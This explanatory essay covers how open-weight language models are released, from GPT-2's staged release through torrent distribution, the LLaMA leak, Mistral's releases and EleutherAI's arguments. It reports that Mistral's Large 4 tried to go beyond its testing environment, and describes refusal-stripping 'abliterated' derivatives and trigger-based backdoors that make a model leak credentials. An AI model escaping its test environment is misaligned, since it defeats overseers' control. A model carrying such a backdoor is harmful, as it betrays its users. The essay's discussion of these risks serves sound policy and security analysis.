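# How open-weight language models are released: torrents, community collectives and the safety arguments

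## What is an open-weight release, and what was the norm before torrents?

In an open-weight release, the developer of an AI language model publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download them, run the model and alter it. Most commercial chatbots instead run on computers that the developer controls, and users send them requests over the internet. Supporters of open weights argue that they spread the benefits of AI beyond a few companies and let outsiders study the models. Opponents of releasing the most capable models this way answer that a developer cannot withdraw weights once they are out, or see who is using them and for what. The argument took its present shape in 2019, when OpenAI, then a small San Francisco laboratory, released a text generator called GPT-2 in steps over nine months instead of publishing the full version at once.

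### Weights, and what people do with them

A language model takes some text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The weights (also called parameters) are the numbers used in that computation. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions fit a very large body of text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from the web, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Running the finished model takes much less work than training it, and requires the file of weights, a short program that does the arithmetic, and a machine with enough memory.

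Memory is often the obstacle to running a model. At two bytes per parameter, the full GPT-2 takes up about 3 gigabytes, which a laptop can hold. Meta's OPT-175B, with 175 billion parameters, needs about 350 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer has. People without the hardware can rent it or pay a hosting company to run the model for them.

GPT-2 was a base model, which only continued text, so it might well respond to a question with more questions. Developers turn a base model into an instruct model by training it further on examples of instructions and good answers. They usually add refusal training to teach it to decline harmful requests, but the underlying knowledge stays in the weights. Any such further training on a smaller set of data is called fine-tuning, and because it starts from a working model, it takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original training.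 For example, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews to produce a model that wrote reviews on request.

Anyone who has the weights can do the same, in any direction. A modified copy that someone else publishes is called a derivative, and some derivatives are made to remove the refusals. These are usually labelled "abliterated". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported more than 8,000 entries under that search term on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

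Open-weight is a narrower claim than open-source. In software, open source means that people may inspect, change and redistribute the code, and in science it implies that they can also reproduce the result. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The final version of GPT-2 is open-weight because OpenAI published the weights but only a portion of the training text. GPT-J counts as open-source because EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, released it with its training data, a collection called the Pile. Everyday usage is looser. CBS News describes Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot, as both open-weight and open-source, using "open-source" to mean only that the source code is public.

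### From closed to free download

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and giving it away. The standard classification is *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which ranks systems from fully closed to fully open and argues that each step towards openness makes outside research easier and risks harder to control. Irene Solaiman had led OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release and later moved to Hugging Face, which funded the paper and whose business depends on shared models. As releases become more open, the developer loses powers roughly as follows.

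| Option | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | All use, since only its own staff have access | Anything | Anyone's access |
| Hosted access | Requests and accounts | Filters, usage limits, the model itself | An account, or the whole service |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Requests, and the data customers train on | The same, and customers' versions | The same, and customers' versions |
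| Gated download | Who received the weights | Later versions only | Future downloads; permission, on paper |
| Free download | At most, the number of downloads from its own page | Later versions only | In practice, nothing |

The largest difference in the table is between the third and fourth rows, which separates hosted models from those people can download. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) lists what a developer can do with a hosted model: update safety filters, cut off access, watch patterns of use, and shut the system down. None of these measures works on a copy on someone else's disk. Anthropic's response to misuse of its hosted Claude models in 2026 is an example of such control. CBS News reports that the company found people using the models in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the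 accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards.

Hosted access can reveal undisclosed information about a model, even though the model itself stays with the company. For example, outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which the company had not disclosed, by running a public test suite through its programming interface.

In a gated download, the developer vets applicants and sends the weights to those it approves, but Solaiman notes that it cannot then tell whether they share a password or the files. She still considers gating a useful but unreliable barrier. Licences have the same weakness. Some forbid specific uses, but a developer can't go to court over a breach it doesn't know about. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models despite an explicit ban.

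In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and gathers evidence at each step before taking the next. Solaiman places staged release near the closed end of a scale of access, though it fits the scale less neatly than other kinds of release because the level of access changes over time. It works only while the developer controls when access widens. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

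### The custom before 2019, and GPT-2

A release norm is a shared expectation among developers about how to publish a model. It covers who gets access, when they get it, what documents come with the model, and what tests are done first. It is not law, so a developer who ignores it risks losing reputation and goodwill rather than being fined.

Before GPT-2, researchers usually released a trained model to everyone at about the time the paper appeared. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the field as usually extremely open about sharing trained models, and the digital-rights group EFF observed that researchers had fully open-sourced most of the previous year's advances in language modelling. The norm seems to have required little testing beyond the benchmark scores in the paper.

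OpenAI broke with this on 14 February 2019. It announced GPT-2, published the smallest of four versions (124 million parameters) and held back the other three along with the dataset and the training code. It said it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said that withholding it would limit how many could do so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

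The term "staged release" came with the second step, in May, when OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version and a large set of sample outputs from all four sizes. It judged the risk of misuse higher than for the smallest model but well below that of the largest, and thought many groups could already train something similar, an early form of what people now call marginal risk. The 774-million version followed in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later documents use the corrected figures.)

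Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions under contract. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the terms in an appendix. A partner could not pass the model on or use it commercially, had to report every four weeks, and had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

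### What OpenAI found

The strongest justification for the last step came from researchers at Cornell University, who asked people to rate the credibility of generated news stories. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. Because the final increase was so small, OpenAI reasoned that publishing the largest model would add little to what the public already had. This was a sensible use of staging because the comparison informed a decision that was still open. But staging also has a limit, since each release makes the next one easier to justify.

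Other results were more worrying. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist), and the resulting models produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. If a 95% detector misclassified human and machine text equally often, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million posts written by people.

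OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff had monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and abuse, and saw some talk of using GPT-2 for spam but no working code. Most of the talk followed the press coverage and had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method catches amateurs but misses states and organised criminals, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with the model. The lack of strong evidence over nine months doesn't show whether the caution worked, because one would expect the same result whether the staged release had prevented harm or GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

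### The criticism

Many researchers thought the decision was a stunt. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the widely used programming library Keras, was among those calling it fear-mongering for publicity, and noted that outsiders could not fully verify the results. EFF objected that a few journalists had received access to the full model before the research was public, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. In Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, Sam Bowman of New York University called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without much lasting gain in safety.

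Howard estimated the cost of reproducing GPT-2. It had about ten times the parameters of its predecessor, which had taken a month to train on 8 graphics processors, so a copy would need about 80 processors for a month. Renting them would have cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 including failed attempts. A government planning to disrupt an election could easily pay this, but a small organisation trying to understand the threat could not. Still, Howard did not conclude that OpenAI should have published at once. He compared that to disclosing a software flaw without warning, thought a couple of months' notice was worth having, and ended by saying that he did not know the answer.

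Replication came roughly on his schedule, and by August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of the policy, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Two researchers from Brown University did publish theirs. One of them, Vanya Cohen, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large generators are the best detectors of their own text. OpenAI's experiments partly contradict him. A detector built on RoBERTa, a language model that does not generate text, beat one built on GPT-2 at equal size, and OpenAI had published sample outputs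 for training detectors. His argument is stronger for fine-tuned versions, which are harder to detect and which nobody can make without the weights.

Others defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that the only sustainable path for the field was to consider how released models could be misused. CSET found that policy specialists largely approved of the decision, even when they doubted that this particular model was risky.

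### Why people still cite it

The policy delayed access to the model by only months. Willison (2024) reports in *GPT-2 five years later* that by June 2024 anyone could train a model of that class from scratch for about $20. The policy is important because it set a precedent, which OpenAI said it wanted to do. Larger language models from other developers were already public by November 2019, and OpenAI went ahead with the last stage largely to provide a complete test case. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy, but she still expected later projects to consider it.

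Some did so at once, including the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which released Grover, a fake news generator built for research on detecting fake news, in stages, and Hugging Face, which withheld some models. These groups could borrow a full set of answers to the four questions. A model would go to vetted partners first and then to everyone, in steps over months. It would come with a model card (a short public description of its uses and limits) and a report on social effects. The release would follow surveys of readers, trials of fine-tuning for propaganda and work on detection.

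GPT-2's staged release did not become standard practice. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Stanford researchers described it as a way to buy time, but warned that when the developer controls early access, auditors may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. They suggested that a neutral board choose who gets access. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a review board for research access. Large companies mostly stopped publishing weights. Solaiman's timeline shows closed and limited access becoming more common from GPT-2 onwards, though models below six billion parameters generally stayed towards the open end. The GPT-2 decision alone does not explain this shift, because models were also becoming products, and OpenAI itself offered GPT-3 only through a hosted interface. In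 July 2025, Özcan and colleagues still found no common standard for when or how to release advanced weights, so one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

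## What happens when a model is released by torrent?

Most free model downloads go through a website such as Hugging Face, which can count them and take a page down. BitTorrent doesn't need such a site, because the people who download a file also share it with each other. In March 2023 someone used it to leak a model that Meta had meant only for approved researchers, and that September the French company Mistral began to publish its own models the same way. Critics objected that nobody could take such a model back, and that Mistral had said nothing about safety when it released its model. The first objection is true, but a model on an ordinary website is nearly as hard to recall once a few people have copied it. The second is stronger, although Mistral's habits were more to blame than BitTorrent.

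### How BitTorrent moves a file

In April 2024, for example, Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B by torrent. The download was 281 GB, according to Willison (2024) in *Mistral tweet a magnet link for mixtral-8x22b*.

The publisher's torrent program treats the files as one long run of bytes and cuts it into pieces of equal size. Suppose each piece is 16 MiB (16,777,216 bytes), a plausible size for a torrent this large. That makes about 16,750 pieces. For each piece the program computes a hash, a short number of fixed length that changes completely if a single byte of the piece changes. In the original version of BitTorrent, each hash is 20 bytes long. The program lists the hashes, file names and file sizes in a description of about 335 kilobytes, then hashes that description. This last hash, written as 40 characters, is the core of the magnet link, which is short enough to fit in a post on X.

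Pasting the link into a torrent program gives it a hash but not the addresses of the computers that hold the file. Many links include the address of a tracker, a server that lists the computers sharing each torrent but does not store the files. The program can also find these computers without a tracker by using the distributed hash table, a directory that torrent programs maintain jointly. Each program in the directory picks a random identifier from the same range of numbers as the hashes and stores the contact lists for torrents whose hashes are close to it. (The distance between two numbers is their bitwise exclusive-or, so numbers are close if their leading binary digits agree.) A program looking for a file sends the hash to a few programs whose addresses it already has, receives the addresses of others that are closer to the hash, and repeats this until it reaches the ones with the list.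 Each round cuts the remaining distance by roughly half or more, so a search among a million computers takes at most about twenty rounds. To join the directory, a program needs the address of a computer already in it, and most programs come with a few built in.

The newcomer then downloads the description from these peers and checks its hash against the link. Next, it requests different pieces from different peers, usually starting with those that the fewest peers have. It checks each piece's hash on arrival, discards any that fail, and offers the rest to others. Once it has the complete file, it is a seeder. A single seeder is enough to keep the file available, which is why 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* described Mistral's first model as essentially impossible to delete.

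Sharing makes distribution much faster. A single source that uploads at 1 Gbit/s needs about 37 minutes to send one copy of Mixtral 8x22B. A source uploading alone at rate s needs N × F / s to send a file of size F to N people. If every downloader also uploads at rate u, the total capacity is s + N × u, and the best possible time is N × F / (s + N × u). The time can't fall below F / s, because the source has to send every piece at least once. The table assumes a source at 1 Gbit/s and downloaders who upload at 100 Mbit/s and download several times faster.

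| People downloading | One source, no sharing | Swarm, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 100 | 2.6 days | 5.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 26 days | 6.2 hours |

Real swarms do worse than this, since people disconnect or stop uploading once they have the model. Still, the download time hardly grows with the number of people downloading, and the original uploader can leave after sending little more than one full copy. Saving bandwidth is unlikely to have been Mistral's main reason for choosing a torrent, because Hugging Face already hosted public models for free.

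### What the hash proves, and what a signature adds

The hashes guarantee that the file matches the link, but they don't show who made the link. Someone could alter Mixtral 8x22B, create a new torrent under a similar name and post that link. Every piece would pass the check, because the new torrent would list the hashes of the altered file. For Mistral's releases, the evidence of origin was that the company's own X account had posted the link. That is decent evidence for anyone who sees the original post, but much weaker for someone who finds a link in a forum a year later.

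(The 20-byte hash also has a known weakness. In 2017 researchers constructed two different files that share one. This could help a dishonest publisher who prepares both files in advance, but nobody has shown how to forge a match for a file that someone else has published. The second version of BitTorrent uses a stronger hash.)

A digital signature is stronger evidence that the file came from its developer. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It hashes the weights and uses the secret key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the file, wherever the copy came from. The check is reliable only if the user has the genuine public key and nobody has stolen the secret one.

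Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning to check a model's signature before testing it. If there is no signature, they say, the company should record the model's integrity as an open risk. They argue that tests only show how a file behaves under the conditions that were tried. Using a public dataset and one rented graphics processor, researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery trained a backdoor into a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that made it reveal a software project's credentials when its input contained a certain trigger. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another kind of backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Ordinary tests without the trigger would probably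 miss both backdoors, but a signature check would catch them if the attacker passed the altered file off as the original.

A signature identifies who is answerable for a file, which is otherwise missing when a model comes from strangers through a torrent swarm. It provides no information about what the developer did in training, and it does not cover derivatives, whose makers would have to sign their own versions.

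### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, four base models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Researchers could apply to download the weights. On 3 March an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of them. Meta asked websites to take down copies and download tools, with some success, but the torrent's users shared the files directly with each other, so there was no central host that Meta could ask to remove them.

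Meta controlled who could use the weights for about a week, until one recipient leaked them. After that, it could rely only on a licence forbidding commercial use, which anonymous users could ignore.

The leak also shows that a matching hash does not establish where a file came from. Researchers approved by Meta could compare the leaked files with their own copies, but everyone else had to rely on what strangers reported. This was a practical danger because LLaMA's files came in a format built on Pickle, which can run arbitrary code on the computer that loads it. Help Net Security reports that attackers have hidden malicious programs in model files of this kind.

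BitTorrent's resistance to takedowns matters most when a model leaks, because the owner wants the copies gone and an ordinary host would have reason to comply. When a developer publishes its own model, usually no one is trying to remove it.

### Mistral 7B

Mistral, a Paris company whose founders came from Google and Meta, released its first model on 27 September 2023, according to its own timeline. The model had about 7 billion parameters and took up roughly 15 GB, small enough for a good home computer. The announcement on X was only a magnet link. 404 Media found it hard not to read this as an ideological statement. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", who want AI development to go as fast as possible, applauded.

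Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled a list of 178 questions and the model's answers. Across this list and 404 Media's own tests, the model discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing, explained how to restore racial segregation in the United States, and gave instructions for suicide, for murdering one's wife and for making crack cocaine. Its behaviour was erratic. It gave seven steps for attacking a woman in the street, but when asked how to beat one's wife, it refused and recommended a therapist.

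Mistral had published a base model and an instruct model. 404 Media names Mistral-7B-v0.1, the base model in the torrent, but Röttger most probably tested the instruct model, which people could get from Hugging Face. The answers contain neat lists of steps and a referral to a therapist, which look much more like the work of an instruct model than of one that only continues text. Mistral also wrote about the instruct model when it responded to the criticism. This is not proof, because a base model will often answer questions if the prompt sets up a pattern of questions and answers. If Röttger did test the instruct model, the headline's "undeletable chatbot" was actually a chatbot hosted on an ordinary website, and only the base model was in the torrent that nobody could delete.

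The distinction also affects how fair the criticism was. Base models normally lack refusals, and Meta's did too. But people talk to instruct models, and Mistral was presenting its model as an alternative to Llama 2, Meta's model of that summer, whose chat version had gone through extensive safety training. Röttger made this comparison himself. His list shows that the model failed on many subjects, but 178 chosen prompts can't establish how often it would fail in ordinary use, or whether anyone could do more harm with the answers than without them.

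His main complaint, which did not depend on any of that, was about openness. He told 404 Media that safety "was not evaluated or even mentioned" in Mistral's public communications, which meant the company had either run no safety tests or not shared the results. He did not say that Mistral should have withheld the model. He thought that if it wanted to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start, and that a well-funded company whose model was likely to have many users had a responsibility to be open about this.

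Some time after Röttger's posts, Mistral in effect conceded the point by adding a notice to the release page. It described the instruct model as a "quick demonstration" that the base model was easy to fine-tune, said the model had no moderation mechanism, and hoped to work with the community on making it respect guardrails. A similar line appeared on Hugging Face. The notice was only a few sentences long, so the delay is hard to excuse by the effort of writing it. Only people who visited those pages could see it, because nobody can edit the contents of a torrent.

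Mistral argued for openness in a blog post published alongside the model. It said that community-backed development was the surest way to fight censorship and bias, and that open models would protect against misuse because public institutions and private companies could audit them for flaws and use them to detect misinformation. The auditing argument has some force, since Röttger and 404 Media found the problems within days and anyone who doubted them could run the same prompts. But when outsiders find problems after release, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, so their audits are a poor reason for the developer to skip its own tests beforehand.

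Defenders of such releases also point out that a language model only repeats information that is already on the internet. 404 Media accepted this but questioned whether it settled the matter. Google has access to the same information, but it put a link to a domestic violence hotline above its other results for "how do I kill my wife", whereas Mistral's model suggested poison or strangling. The defence still seems fairly good for the examples on Röttger's list, since nobody needs a language model to think of poison, though a person in crisis who asks about suicide may well be better off with a hotline than with an answer. It does not address his complaint about disclosure, because a developer can owe its users an account of what the model will do even when the information is already public.

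### Torrents as a house style

Mistral released another model, Mixtral 8x7B, by torrent on 8 December 2023. It is a mixture of experts, a design that divides part of the network into several subnetworks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each word fragment. Willison writes in *Mixtral of experts* that Mistral posted the 87 GB torrent "with no additional context" and published a full write-up three days later, with an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits nearly any use. He called the bare link a neat marketing trick. Jay Scambler, an advocate of open-source AI, told VentureBeat that Mistral was probably trying to create buzz. Google had launched its Gemini models the same week with polished videos, one of which drew heavy criticism for its editing, and Mistral looked better by comparison.

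During those three days, people had the model without its documentation and worked out what they could. A Reddit post identified the design from the files, described the model as a scaled-down GPT-4, and correctly stated that it used two of its eight experts at a time. The model's safety was harder to judge. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, observed that it seemed to have no guardrails, but when VentureBeat asked a version running on Hugging Face how to make napalm, it refused. The torrent probably contained the base model while the website was running an instruct version, and a short note with the torrent would have cleared up the confusion.

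Mistral's free model was useful to others, and it also advertised the stronger model the company was selling. Gizmodo's *Buzzy Startup Just Dumps AI Model That Beats GPT-3.5* quotes Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, on "an open, responsible and decentralised approach to technology". In the same few days, Mistral opened a paid hosted service offering the stronger model, Mistral-medium, whose weights it did not release. It also raised $415 million at a $2 billion valuation and was reportedly lobbying for lighter treatment of open-source AI in the EU's AI Act.

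Elon Musk's company xAI published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding commitment to openness. With 314 billion parameters, the model was far larger than anything Mistral had released. Like Mistral, xAI used a magnet link, but it put the link on a GitHub page with the code, the Apache 2.0 licence and the model's specifications, and also offered the weights on Hugging Face. In its announcement, xAI said Grok-1 was a raw base model that had not been fine-tuned for dialogue. The GitHub page listed no safety tests, but the release shows that a developer can distribute a model by torrent and still describe it from the first day.

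When Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B on 10 April 2024, Willison called the raw torrent link the company's "now standard operating procedure". He said, based on rumours on Twitter, that the model could handle 65,536 tokens (word fragments) at once.

### Can a developer take a model back?

Five days later, another release showed that a model can stay available after its developers withdraw it, even without a torrent. A Microsoft research team put WizardLM-2 on Hugging Face on 15 April 2024, with its largest version built on Mixtral 8x22B. Within about a day the team took it down and explained on X that it had accidentally skipped the toxicity testing required by Microsoft's release process. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and they uploaded them to Hugging Face again under their own accounts, as the model's Apache 2.0 licence allowed.

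The weights became irretrievable without a torrent, once people outside Microsoft had complete copies, which happens within hours of any popular release. BitTorrent does not much shorten the time a developer has to change its mind. If the developer stops seeding before it has sent out every piece, the swarm is left with an incomplete file. Sending out every piece of a 281 GB model takes at least 37 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. On an ordinary website, the developer has until the first visitor finishes downloading, which takes equally long at the same speed.

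A torrent swarm has no operator who can be asked to take a model down. Hugging Face could have removed the re-uploaded copies of WizardLM-2 if Microsoft had insisted, and the model would then have been much harder to find, even if it survived on private disks. Downloaders can also keep using a torrent's magnet link to find the surviving copies and verify them, whereas people who got WizardLM-2 from a stranger's account had to trust the stranger unless they could compare hashes with the original.

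In one respect, torrents are less permanent than websites. A torrent stays available only as long as somebody seeds it, and few people will keep hundreds of gigabytes online for a model that newer ones have surpassed. Hugging Face keeps storing old models whether or not anyone still cares about them. Calling a torrent "undeletable" therefore means that nobody can deliberately remove it, but it can still disappear if people stop seeding it.

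Users also want permanence. *Mistral AI*, on systems-analysis.ru, notes that Mistral retired Mistral 7B from its hosted service on 30 March 2025, while the weights remained available under their licence. Customers of the hosted version had to switch to another model, but anyone with a copy of the weights could keep using the model, and researchers could still repeat experiments on exactly the same one.

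Compared with a website, BitTorrent removes more features than it adds. A developer that posts a public magnet link can't vet people or ask them to accept terms before they download the model. It also receives no download count, although anyone who joins the swarm can see the other members' internet addresses and make a rough estimate. The developer therefore gets less information than a website would provide, while everyone else gets more. Hugging Face displays a model card on the download page, and the developer can revise it when someone finds a problem. A torrent may include the same text, but people see it only after they have started the download, and a corrected version needs a new link while the old one still works. Hugging Face also scans uploads for malicious code, though security researchers at F5 Labs warn against treating such scans as a guarantee.

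Developers can avoid most of these losses by putting the magnet link on a page with a model card, a signature and test results, as xAI did in part. They can't add access restrictions or correct the released copy afterwards.

### How Mistral released Large 4

Mistral has since moved to ordinary hosting. It released Large 3 in December 2025 through Hugging Face and several cloud platforms, and Small 4 in March 2026 through Hugging Face and its own API. heise online's *Mistral AI* reports that the weights of Medium 3.5, released in April, also went to Hugging Face. Mistral had meanwhile turned from a start-up seeking attention into a supplier to governments and large firms, which expect a contract and documentation.

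Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", has a trillion parameters, of which it uses about 52 billion at a time. Mistral opened a hosted preview on 6 October 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights on 27 October. According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, cybersecurity experts and government authorities would first test a less restricted version. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that the company had expected and prevented this. The weights appeared on Hugging Face two days late, on 29 October.

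This was a staged release, like GPT-2's, but it took three weeks instead of nine months and began with hosted access rather than the weights of a smaller version. Before the outside tests began, Mistral had already set a date for the last stage. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports that the weights were to follow once security tests were complete, so a bad result might have delayed them, but Mistral has not described any finding that would have stopped the release. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three more weeks of training in the meantime raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line programming, from 28% to 41%. Unless the testers received later versions, they examined a noticeably weaker model than the one the public got.

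Mistral provides far more safety information than it did in 2023. Its announcement reports that the model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate Mistral measured among open models. Its chart shows Kimi K3 at 94%, GLM-5.3 at 87% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 51%. The company made these measurements itself, using only the cyber-related prompts in three public test sets. They describe the model as shipped, before anyone has fine-tuned it to stop refusing. The outside testers quoted in the announcement, such as the consulting firm Booz Allen, vouch for the model's ability to find vulnerabilities, not for the safety of publishing it.

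Part of the same document supports the view that the release added little risk. Mistral says in its summary that Large 4 leads open-weight models in defensive security, but its own chart shows Large 4 behind two others on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and repair software flaws. Large 4 scored 51%, MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56% and a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 57%. An attacker choosing a downloadable model by that measure already had two better options, both Chinese.

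News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral acknowledges the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted its safeguards accordingly. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, reports the company's warning that the safeguards in its API do not automatically carry over to copies hosted by others, so those who run the model have to supply their own. Stock told reporters that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access". CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* points out that this protects users from being cut off and also lets anyone use the model. Protection from being cut off had become a selling point by then because the United States had temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June, as iXBT also reports.

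Mistral argues for publishing a model with these abilities because defenders need it. The company says that Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench, a set of security exercises, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the work. Defenders often have to exploit a flaw to prove it is real, and a filter that blocks attackers will block this too. However, the gap in scores reflects refusals more than ability, and closed developers can give vetted defenders a less restricted version, as Mistral did before the release. Open weights give the same access to defenders whom no company has vetted and to attackers.

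Mistral's licence for Large 4 is stricter than the Apache 2.0 licence it used for Mixtral in the torrent years. news.at reports that anyone offering Large 4 as a service needs a separate commercial licence from Mistral. The restriction protects the company's hosting income but does little to prevent misuse, since an attacker who runs the model privately is not offering a service.

When Mistral previewed Large 4, Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company had promised details of the architecture, the safety tests and the later stages of training. The weights came with a model card describing the architecture and the hardware the model needs. Mistral's page for Large 3 includes a documentation file and classifies the model as a "General Purpose AI Model", a category in the EU's AI Act. For Large 4, news.at found nothing in the company's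 documents about how the model is classified, and in particular whether it counts as a model with systemic risk. If it does, the Act's exemptions for freely licensed models would not apply.

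## How do community collectives decide what to release?

Mistral trained Large 4, arranged its tests and chose its release date, so one company could take responsibility for the whole release. In a collective, several people or institutions share that work. A collective here is a group of volunteers or loosely connected organisations that makes models with donated or pooled computers and has no single product to sell. Research collectives such as EleutherAI argued openly about whether to publish and wrote down their reasons. People who modify existing models mostly decide alone whether to upload the result. When a model is trained on computers belonging to many owners, a company has so far decided what to publish, but the participants may have copies of the weights before any official release.

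### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. One of its three founders was Connor Leahy, who had decided the year before not to publish his copy of GPT-2. *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's account of its own history, describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. In 2021 the group published GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. It published GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. Stella Biderman, who now heads EleutherAI, wrote in a statement for the US Senate that each was the largest open-source language model in the world when it was released.

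EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued that some safety research requires the weights of a large model. Some abilities appear only in larger models, and researchers need the weights to trace how a model computes its answers. GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe, so models of its size seemed safe enough to study, and the group wanted that work to start before more dangerous models arrived.

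EleutherAI also thought that withholding a model would achieve little. It estimated that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage of GPT-3's release by publishing the paper, which showed that enlarging a known design was enough to build such a model. Several well-funded organisations were already building their own versions. The group expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause over 99% of the harm, and believed that nobody could keep the technology from them. Leahy made a similar argument in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*. He said that convincing machine-made text would get cheaper whatever EleutherAI did, so its biggest influence would be to give academics access.

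This argument holds only if the dangerous actors can afford to train their own model. That is plausible for propaganda, since a government can afford one. It is less convincing for harms that one person could cause with good instructions, because that person could never have trained a 20-billion-parameter model but can easily download one. Few such harms were within reach with models as weak as GPT-3, and EleutherAI did not claim that its reasoning would hold for every future model. It said it would not release a one-quadrillion-parameter model, more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, because no one could know what it might do. It did not name a lower threshold or a test for finding one.

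Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) also argued in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that the release would hardly help the organisations pushing hardest for more capable models, which already had better ones, but would give researchers without funding a model whose internals they could study. They objected, too, that people who wanted to keep language models from the public still used the models themselves. That is a fair complaint about concentrated power but a weak reply on safety, since a company that keeps its weights can at least cut off a customer who misuses the model. They concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, but said that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release".

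The people who built the model also judged its risks. Four of them wrote the paper's section on what the model meant for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Several outsiders, including John Schulman of OpenAI, commented on drafts, but the paper mentions no outside body with a vote on the release. CoreWeave, a cloud company, supplied the 96 graphics processors, which ran for 1,830 hours, about 11 weeks. It could have stopped the project by refusing to supply them, but the paper mentions no conditions that it set.

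### BLOOM and its licence

BigScience, a year-long research workshop coordinated by Hugging Face, released BLOOM in July 2022. EleutherAI lists BigScience among the projects its members helped start or contributed to. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3, and was trained on text in 46 human languages. More than a thousand researchers took part in the workshop, and French public bodies paid for computing time on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer near Paris.

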